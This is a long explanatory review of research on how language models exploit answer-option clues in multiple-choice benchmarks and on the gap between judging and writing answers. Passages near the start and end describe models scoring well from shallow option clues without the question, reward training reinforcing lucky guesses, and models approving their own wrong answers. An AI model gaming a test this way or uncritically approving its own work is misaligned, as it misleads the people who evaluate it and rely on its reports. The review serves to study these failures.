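*LongAudioSpan*'s pipeline discarded any question that a language model could answer from the question and options without the recording, but GPT-5.4 still scored 40.9% that way on the finished benchmark, against 25% for guessing. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* reports that on RACE, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.3% of questions correctly with the passage and 67.4% without it. General knowledge must account for some of the score without the passage, because the model could still see the question.

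### Training on multiple-choice questions

Shortcuts could do more harm if training rewards them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the chosen letter, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-reasoned choice. On the question about the actress's birthday, the model reasoned that New Zealand's national holiday is in February, then ruled out three dates in June and July for being "too close to the New Year". It picked the right date from the remaining two, which were also in July, so a reward for the correct letter would have reinforced this reasoning.

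Liu and colleagues trained two small vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro and on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, before and after this training.

| Model and test | With options, before and after (%) | Written answers, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, MMMU | 46.6 → 50.9 | 11.8 → 11.6 |
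| 7 billion parameters, MMMU | 51.6 → 56.4 | 21.4 → 17.1 |
| 3 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | 39.5 → 47.4 | 21.1 → 20.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | 53.4 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 27.0 |

They conclude that this training hurts written answers, but only one of the four results, the larger model's 4.3-point loss on MMMU, is strong evidence of harm. The other three losses were all under one point, or about three questions at most on tests of roughly 400 to 500 written questions. The table better supports a weaker claim, that gains on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to written answers.

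Their alternative, ReVeL, uses a language model to rewrite the questions before training. Most become questions that can be answered with a number, a few words or a short sentence. Questions that make no sense without their options become true-or-false questions about each option. Training on 20,000 rewritten questions gave about the same multiple-choice scores as training on the originals and raised accuracy on written answers by about six points.

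### When using the options is a flaw

Raman and colleagues calculate "exploitation" (E) as the difference between two scores, so despite its name, it doesn't show whether a model cheated. A model that tries four candidates in an equation and a model that picks the odd one out could have the same E. Whether either method is acceptable depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that helps a pharmacist choose from the drugs in stock will always have a list, and ruling out the unsuitable ones is part of the job. If the same model has to answer customers' questions without a list, its score with options will overstate how well it does.

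Shallow clues are a flaw in both cases. They come from the habits of whoever wrote the list, and they may disappear when someone else writes it. It is hard to tell whether a model is using these clues or reasoning from real knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the questions from 12 newer models, and all of them still scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. They then sorted 180 written explanations from three of the models by hand. Some explanations relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed what several options had in common or tried to guess the question.

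Explanations that used the shallow clues were more likely to end in a wrong answer. On ARC, when a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Some of those matches could come from having seen the question in training, although none was word for word. The explanations may also leave out what drove a choice, but when the researchers planted clues such as duplicate options, the explanations did mention them.

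*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faulty questions, applies this distinction by flagging a question if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda can, choosing the soda can because it is the only drink would count as a shortcut, but choosing it after working out that the question is probably about recycling would not.

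The rule is sensible, but it can err in both directions. It would flag a model that spots the one option written in real legal language without knowing what the question was, even though that model may know the law well. A model that remembers the question from its training data would pass.

A more direct test is to change the options so that the suspected clue favors a different one. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer but belongs in a kitchen, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

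## Recognising answers the model cannot produce

Models are often better at judging a single proposed answer than at writing their own, even though a yes/no question gives them no other options to compare or rule out. A model that cannot name the capital of Burkina Faso may still accept Ouagadougou and reject Bobo-Dioulasso, the country's second city. This difference is called the generation-verification gap. The gap can also be reversed, with a model writing answers better than it judges them.

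### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues distinguish between factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, and recognising it. Factual questions have a definite answer, and researchers can trace both recall and recognition to particular sentences in the training data.

A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking it. You can check a completed sudoku by going once through its rows, columns and boxes, but filling one in may take a lot of trial and error. Solutions are as easy to grade as factual answers, but a model seems to learn how to find them from many scattered training examples.

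The gap between recognising good writing and producing it is harder to measure because there is no answer key. A model may prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to match it, but whether that preference is right is a matter of taste.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave an early account of the gap between recognising good answers and producing them. They trained OpenAI models to summarise what a passage says about a topic, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write criticisms of it. Each model learned all three tasks together, so anything it knew when judging should also have been available when writing. They argued that a model can still make mistakes it is able to spot because "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them".

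They measured a generator-discriminator gap, which is positive if a model can tell its good answers from its poor ones well enough to improve its output by choosing among them. They also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was poor with how well it could explain why. This second gap did not clearly shrink in larger models, so they could probably detect flaws that they did not describe. The criticisms that models did write helped people, who found a deliberately planted flaw in a summary 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without.

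### Measuring both abilities

For factual questions, Davidson and colleagues define generation utility as the average probability that the model writes the true answer:

U_G = average of P(model writes the true answer | question)

Verification utility depends on how often people propose wrong answers. If that share is α, then

U_V = (1 − α) × P(model accepts a true answer) + α × P(model rejects a false answer)

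When 90% of the proposals are true, a model that always says yes earns 0.9. They therefore subtract what a model would earn by always giving the more common verdict:

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

The experiments set α = 0.5, which gives the plain average of the two success rates described earlier. A perfect judge then has a U_V′ of 0.5, and doubling U_V′ gives the usual chance correction for two options.

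### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the companies knows how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. To control this, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts on subjects such as politics, medicine and religion. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact, using one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The training text contained only statements, and the researchers tested the models with questions after every pass through it.

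All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could write them. At one stage, a model's verdicts could be well above chance while almost all its written answers were wrong. Guessing cannot explain this, because a model that could judge only the facts it could write would have scored close to 50% on the verdicts. More training usually closed the gap between judging and writing, and did so faster in larger models, though the gap never fully closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

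The researchers then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models soon lost most of their ability to write the invented answers. Their accuracy at judging claims true or false fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. Judging may need a weaker memory than writing, though the study did not test this explanation. A faint link between Hoibalbali and the disease might be enough to tell a true claim from a false one, but too faint to make "Hoibalbali" the most probable answer.

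In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer. The models then wrote the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong. News is similar, since an article about a company's new chief executive may never mention the previous one.

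Two details of the design weaken these results somewhat. First, the paper's examples of false claims pair an invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject those and accept the true claims because it had seen the two invented names in the same training text, without remembering which cure went with which disease. Pairing the cure with another invented disease from the training set would have been a harder test. Second, in the results on updating, accepting both answers is not always a contradiction, because a disease can have two cures.

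A test with pop charts avoids the second problem, because only one song can hold a given position in a given week. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a certain week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs from one week before or after. This could mean that old answers survive an update, but the models might also be unsure of the dates. For Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks were about as hard to reject as songs from earlier ones, which fits confusion about dates at least as well as it fits surviving old answers.

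### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The same study tested these commercial models on three kinds of real fact from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The press covers share prices heavily, while few people write about old lottery numbers. The false versions changed the index value by up to 2%, the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, or two of the five main lottery numbers.

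The models could neither write nor judge answers about the oldest and least covered events. They could judge answers about better-covered events but not reliably write them, and could do both for the best-covered events. They reached this last stage earliest with share prices and never fully reached it with lottery numbers.

The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort. As in the earlier SimpleQA table, the third column shows the score expected if a model either knows the answer or guesses.

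| Model | Right answers written, % | Right verdicts predicted with guessing, % | Right verdicts, % | True answers accepted, % | False answers rejected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 72.5 | 73 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 65 | 63 | 71 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 50 | 39 | 49 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82.5 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 81 | 82 | 89 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 68 | 67 | 78 | 56 |

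Guessing would account for almost all of GPT-5.4's raw gap of 28 points. For five of the six models, the gap was within two points of the one expected from guessing. These averages are therefore poor evidence that the models recognise facts they cannot write, although they may hide real gaps on some facts and unusually bad judging on others.

The mini, nano and Flash models were made by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap, and the raw gap does grow from 28 points in GPT-5.4 to 39 in nano, and from 18 in Gemini 3.1 Pro to 31 in Flash Lite. But guessing would also widen the gap, because a model that can write fewer answers has more questions on which a lucky verdict adds to it.

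Distillation also seems to make some models too likely to accept false answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as good at rejecting false answers as at accepting true ones, while Flash Lite was 22 points worse at rejecting false answers than at accepting true ones. The nano model refused to write most answers on the less covered subjects but never refused to judge an answer, even though its judgements were less accurate than chance.

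Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed the number of right answers written, which makes sense because thinking for longer cannot supply a lottery number that the model never stored. The extra effort did change the models' verdicts. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of true answers, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%. Flash Lite accepted fewer true answers and rejected more false ones.

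In parts of the data, the model judges answers better than its ability to produce them would predict. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 wrote the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its verdicts were therefore right 84% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if it knew only the scores it could write and guessed on the rest. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 game, and Alice is right. If they ask the model about each score separately, multiplying the rates gives the probability that it accepts both scores, only Alice's, only Bob's, or neither.

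| | Rejects Bob's score (0.88) | Accepts Bob's score (0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts Alice's score (0.80)** | 70.4% | 9.6% |
| **Rejects Alice's score (0.20)** | 17.6% | 2.4% |

So the model accepts only Alice's score about 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both 10% and neither 17.6%. If they asked it for the score instead, it would give Alice's half the time. Otherwise it would probably give a score that neither had suggested, so it would rarely favour Bob that way either.

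Multiplying assumes that the two verdicts are independent, but some games are probably harder than others. If t is the chance that both verdicts are wrong, Bob alone wins with probability t and Alice alone with probability 0.68 + t. If the verdicts are independent, t is 0.024, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.12 with the same acceptance and rejection rates. Mistakes do cluster across models, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepting the same false basketball score 2.3 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent.

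### A bound on writing errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model's errors in judging statements set a minimum for its errors in writing them. The proof starts with a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. The training text contains only valid ones. To test judging, draw half the statements from the training text and half at random from the errors. Count the model as accepting a statement if it would write it with a probability above 1/|E|. Then

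writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in its training text.

The proof treats the two kinds of judging mistake separately, starting with false statements that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error.

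The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose a share b of the training text falls at or below the threshold. Since half the test comes from this text, these rejections add b/2 to the judging error. By the definition of δ, the model writes statements at or below the threshold with total probability at least b − δ. At most |V| of those statements are valid, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, are errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

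In the version for questions, |V| is the largest number of valid replies to any question and |E| is the smallest number of wrong ones. For a question about someone's birthday, there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. With a judging error of 20% and a δ of 0.01, at least 38% of the replies would be wrong.

When a question has only a few possible answers, |V|/|E| is too large for the bound to be useful. For questions with C options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove separately that the writing error is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest judging error that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. With four options, this factor is 1.5.

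The main bound relies on δ being small, which Kalai and colleagues expect after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. If a model wrote the statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so pretraining should make δ small. Later training can increase it again. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it no longer matches the training text. The theorem therefore does not make false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, but such errors would probably lead the model to make more of its own, so this assumption does not weaken the conclusion much.

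Much of the factor of two again comes from guessing, since someone who knows nothing gets about half of the verdicts wrong but nearly all of the written answers. Rearranging the bound shows that the share of valid replies cannot exceed the chance-corrected judging score, 1 − 2 × judging error, by more than the two small terms. The commercial models' averages happen to lie close to that limit. GPT-5.4 wrote 45% of the answers correctly and had a corrected judging score of 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 66%. But the theorem does not apply directly to these models, because they have had further training and give their verdicts in words, whereas the judge in the theorem uses only the probability of writing each statement.

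### Right answers that a model almost never writes

Asking a model whether an answer is correct can reveal knowledge that its probability of writing that answer does not. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of evidence about what a model knows: the probability that it writes an answer, the probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from the hidden states whether an answer is right. They measured knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

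The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers added the right answer if it was missing. So the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, which are likely to be harder to reject than random wrong answers.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW".

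| Proposed answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

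For every model and type of question, the probability of "True" ranked answers better than the probability of writing them. The probe beat the best of the other scores by 40% on average. Its advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

On 9% of questions, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one attempt. The share was still 7.2% when the researchers counted only questions where the model had written no right answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

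This is strong evidence that the models stored information they could not put into a written answer, but it does not mean they could use it in a verdict. The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, so it had help that the model does not have. Ranking answers well also does not guarantee a correct yes or no on each one. In the Volvo example, the probe gave its top answer a score of only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer on the list. Gemma itself gave "True" a probability above 0.9 for both BMW and Volvo, so Davidson and colleagues' balanced test would have penalised it for accepting BMW.

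### Training a model on its own verdicts

If a model judges answers better than it writes them, developers can let it write many answers, keep those it judges correct and train it on them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the generation-verification gap as the gain from this filtering, before any training. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers to a question are right, and it keeps 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% among all the answers to 60% among those it keeps, so the gap is 20 percentage points. They also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. Here accuracy could rise by at most 60 points, so the relative gap is 20/60, or one third.

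Researchers had models write 128 answers to each mathematics problem and check every one. The smallest models gained almost nothing from their own checks. With some ways of checking, such as reasoning in writing and then giving a mark out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing used in pretraining. When the researchers trained models on the answers kept after checking and repeated the process, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, so later versions were less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

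Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved only 8.8% of a set of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, but 25.8% of the solutions it kept after checking were right. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, although sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues suggest that these models could not reason well enough to check a sudoku, even with instructions.

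On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering improved accuracy by less than one point for every Qwen-2 model. This seems to contradict the evidence for a factual gap. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen these facts often enough to write and judge them equally well. That can explain the result on only some of the questions, because the largest model wrote correct answers to just 41% of them. Most of the others would have to involve facts that it could neither write nor judge.

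The two studies also measured different things, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to judge, while Song and colleagues had the model judge only answers it had written. A model's own mistakes are likely to be the wrong answers it most readily judges correct, and filtering cannot keep a right answer that the model never wrote. Gekhman and colleagues' results show how much this second limit can matter. Their models' most probable answers, built token by token, were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to pick from 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing, the probe picked correctly 32.0% of the time.

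## Writing better than judging

Some studies report the opposite gap, in which models write good answers but judge answers badly. These studies measure different things, and few show a model scoring higher at writing than at judging on the same scale.

### Better than people at writing, worse at choosing

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models can learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding that people need in order to produce it. Their hypothesis compares a model with people who write equally well. If g is a score for generation and u a score for understanding, then on a given task

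g(people) = g(model) ⟹ u(people) − u(model) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin.

The study measured understanding in two ways. One, the selective test, gives the model a task to answer in writing, then a version of the same task with a list of candidate answers. It covered 13 language datasets on dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and logical inference. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were leading models in 2023 but have since been superseded. Paid online workers judged whether the written answers were correct. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on 7.

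These results do not show that the models wrote better than they chose. Suppose people write acceptable answers to 80% of questions and choose correctly on 95%, while a model scores 90% on writing and 92% on choosing. The model fits the paradox, but it does better at choosing. In the study's image tests, for example, the models were more accurate at choosing pictures than at generating them, but West and colleagues count this as support because people chose better still. Those tests also used separate models for the two tasks, with Midjourney generating the pictures and two versions of CLIP choosing among them.

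The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The human writing score came from the datasets' reference answers, which other people had written, and the human choosing score came from the online workers. The comparison therefore does not show how well the same person writes and chooses.

In the interrogative test, the model writes a text and then answers questions about it. For example, it writes an article to fit a given summary, then must pick the best summary of that article from a list. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. Both models often made mistakes, and people answered the same questions about the models' texts more accurately. West and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would answer almost perfectly about their own texts.

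*GuessBench* (2025) reports a higher raw score for producing than for recognising. Gemini 2.0 Flash made acceptable pictures of Minecraft buildings and objects for 80% of 100 prompts, but identified only 40% of players' creations. The two tasks differ in more than format, because the model can make any plausible lighthouse but must give the one right name for a player's creation.

### When a model contradicts itself

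In September 2023, ChatGPT answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves this way. A model that approved all its own answers would look perfectly consistent, so on three tasks they randomly asked for either a right or a wrong answer before asking the model for a verdict on it. On the other three, the model chose between two texts shown in random order. A pair of replies is consistent if the verdict matches what the first prompt asked for, which would happen half the time by chance.

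GPT-4 was consistent on 95% of factual questions and 94% of rewriting tasks, but on only 76% of additions and subtractions. It was consistent 62% of the time when it had to change one number in a calculation to reach a new total, and 52% of the time when it had to write in keeping with a persona. It averaged 76% over these five tasks, and GPT-3.5 averaged 79%. Li and colleagues excluded the GPT models from the sixth task, giving harmless replies to harmful questions, because they gave the same stock reply every time.

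An inconsistent pair of replies does not show which one was wrong. Li and colleagues also scored writing and judging separately for Alpaca-30B, an open model. The third column below applies the usual correction for guessing between two options.

| Task | Right verdicts, % | Corrected for chance, % | Good written answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 74.3 | 48.6 | 66.8 |
| Changing a number to reach a total | 97.0 | 94.0 | 44.1 |
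| Factual questions | 65.4 | 30.8 | 66.3 |
| Keeping to a persona | 81.7 | 63.4 | 41.8 |
| Rewriting in a given style | 75.4 | 50.8 | 89.2 |
| Harmless replies | 85.7 | 71.4 | 75.4 |

Alpaca's raw judging score was higher than its writing score on four tasks, but on only two after correction. On the task of reaching a new total, most of the inconsistency came from wrong answers that the model correctly rejected. The factual questions are better evidence of weak judging, although the model had to tell a right answer from a misleading one it had written itself.

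Researchers tried to make Alpaca more consistent by training it only on pairs in which its judgment agreed with its written answer, without telling it which answers were right. After three rounds, its average consistency had risen from 65% to 94%. Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, left it at 63%. But consistent answers can still be wrong. On factual questions, consistency rose from 80% to 96%, while the share of written answers that were correct rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%.

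### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models can improve their results by choosing among their own answers. Fourteen models, now also superseded, wrote several answers to each question and then had to pick the best.

gain = score of the chosen answer − score of a randomly picked answer

Picking at random gives an average gain of zero, so this measure needs no correction for chance. If three of five answers are right, a random pick scores 60% on average and a perfect judge scores 100%. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the choice doesn't affect the score.

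The tasks were school mathematics, factual questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions. The gain was significantly above zero in only two combinations of model and task, and it was small in both. On factual questions, Llama-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1. GPT-4-turbo went from 93.6% to 94.3% in mathematics and from 79.9% to 80.1% on factual questions.

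A gain that is not significant could still be real, and the strongest models had small gains on almost every task. On factual questions, the average change was a loss of one point, but only because Llama-2-7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The other 13 models gained 0.2 points on average. Even a model that knew nothing could match a random pick, so a fall that large suggests that Llama-2-7B had trouble with the choosing format. The study therefore shows that these models were poor at picking out their best answers, but it does not establish that they write better than they judge.

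### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use concepts that they can define. They argue that a few exam questions are enough to test people because someone who defines a haiku correctly can normally also recognise and write one. If a model can define a concept but not use it, passing the exam proves much less. They call this gap between defining and using a concept "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend.

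Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. For concepts a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classifying rate is doubled so that guessing scores 1, so the models misclassified 27.5% of the examples. They did worse at classifying than at writing only after this adjustment for guessing.

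The main contrast is thus between explaining a concept and using it, and a model can do either in writing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. It then recognised that the word did not rhyme, so it judged better than it wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar "knowing-doing gap", in which a model states the right procedure for solving a problem but makes mistakes when carrying it out. If the model writes the procedure as code, ordinary software can run it correctly.

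Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so only 1.5% of the time, so some of the inconsistency may have been a weakness of particular models. The study did not measure how often people fail the same tasks after giving a correct definition.

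### Newer reasoning models

No one seems to have directly rerun these tests on the latest models. In the nearest recent study, *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to solve mathematics problems and to grade solutions. Some of the solutions had the right final answer but flawed reasoning. The researchers had created the flaws by leaving out a premise, shuffling the steps, deleting a step or substituting a circular argument. They also tested 195 people.

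| Task | People, % correct | Nine models, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8 | 94.7 or more |
| Approving a sound solution | 83.1 | 90.5 or more |
| Marking down a wrong answer with flawed reasoning | 80.3 | 97.4 or more |
| Marking down a right answer with flawed reasoning | 74.5 | 25.2 to 83.4 |

In the last row, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution's reason for answering 20 trucks is that 20 is the number that fits. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

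The researchers tested whether correct final answers misled the models. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to each final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then reversed between 50% and 87% of their verdicts, so they had evidently relied more on the final answer than on the argument for it.

The comparison with people is less exact than it looks in the table. People saw only school-level problems, while the models also graded solutions to harder ones and did worse on those. People were also close to chance at noticing a deleted step. The solving score depends only on the final answer, so a model could get credit despite reasoning that a strict grader would mark down.

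When one of two answers is wrong, solving the problem first should help a model choose between them. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models pick the better of two responses. Even on problems they could solve, the models picked the worse response 15% to 35% of the time. When the prompt included the right answer, accuracy rose to about 95%, so the models could compare answers well but often failed to work out the right one while judging. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to solve each problem before judging, and its average accuracy on four judging benchmarks rose from 67% to 73%. However, solving first cannot fully fix judging, because checking a final answer does not reveal a flawed argument for it.

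### Why models misjudge answers

Hard distractors explain much of the difficulty of choosing. When West and colleagues gave GPT-4 off-topic distractors, it chose the right summary every time, but with subtly wrong ones its accuracy fell to 19%, while people's accuracy stayed high. Jiang and colleagues made their test easier by replacing a model's wrong answers with right answers to other questions, and accuracy on factual questions was then much higher for choosing than for writing. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models judge answers from 15 models and found that errors by stronger models were harder to catch. Weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A judge's score can therefore fall because the models it is judging have improved.

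The difficulty of judging also depends on who made the mistake. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models graded other models' solutions accurately but real students' solutions much less accurately. Accuracy on machine-written work is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would grade schoolwork.

Another possible cause is that most training rewards writing. Jiang and colleagues found that two models from the Flan family, which had learned to fill in missing text as well as to continue it, gained 4 to 6 points on both sets of factual questions by choosing among their own answers. The researchers caution that these models also had different training data. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A small model trained to check solutions became better at catching errors than the same model trained to write them. But practice at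 judging is not always enough. Sun, Yeo and colleagues also found that models trained to score each step of a solution made similar mistakes on flawed arguments for right answers.

Models also tend to approve whatever they are asked to judge. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B to answer about 7,200 trivia questions and then judge its answers. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About 82% of its verdicts were correct, but because 75.5% of its answers were right, it would have scored 75.5% by approving everything. Averaging its accuracy on right answers (98%) and wrong ones (32%) gives 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found an even stronger tendency in Claude Sonnet 4, which marked nearly every step of difficult mathematical proofs as correct.

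Gemma approved fewer wrong answers when they were not its own, especially if they had nothing to do with the question, so this tendency is not a fixed habit of saying yes. Kumaran and colleagues used d′, which allows for a general leaning towards yes, to measure how well the model's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. The d′ score was 1.67 for the model's own answers, 2.57 when the researchers supplied plausible wrong answers, and 5.08 when they supplied unrelated ones.

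A model may find its own mistakes hard to reject because whatever made them probable as answers also makes them look right. Or they may be difficult mistakes that any judge would miss. To separate these explanations, *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, all six were still more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' mistakes. A model that accepted 40% of comparable errors by others would therefore accept 61% to 85% of its own.

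Without this kind of control, a model can easily seem to favor its own solutions when they are just harder to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the fewest errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions.

### Probabilities and verdicts

These findings are compatible with the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved, under which a model that rarely writes errors must also be good at judging. The judge in their theorem uses only the model's probability of writing each answer, while the studies above ask the model for a verdict. The theorem does not require the two to agree.

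*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model, Gemma-2-2B, whose most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but which answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. A judge based on its writing probabilities would probably accept the statement that the model rejected. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar split in the larger Gemma. Among its wrong answers, the probability of the answer did not help predict whether the model would approve it, but the confidence the model had stated beforehand predicted this fairly well.

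The theorem also uses wrong answers that are easier to spot than those in the tests by Jiang and Kumaran and their colleagues. It draws them evenly from all possible errors, so the mistakes a model makes most often carry little weight. In the tests, the model mainly has to catch those frequent mistakes.

Even a perfectly consistent model could give an answer a low probability and still approve it. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how the two should be related. Let V be the probability that the model believes an answer is right, G the probability that it writes the answer when asked for a right one, and W the probability that it writes it when asked for a wrong one. If the model writes only what it believes fits the request, then

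G = V × a and W = (1 − V) × b

Here a is the average probability of picking this answer when the model believes it is right, and b is the same for when it believes it is wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × (b / a)

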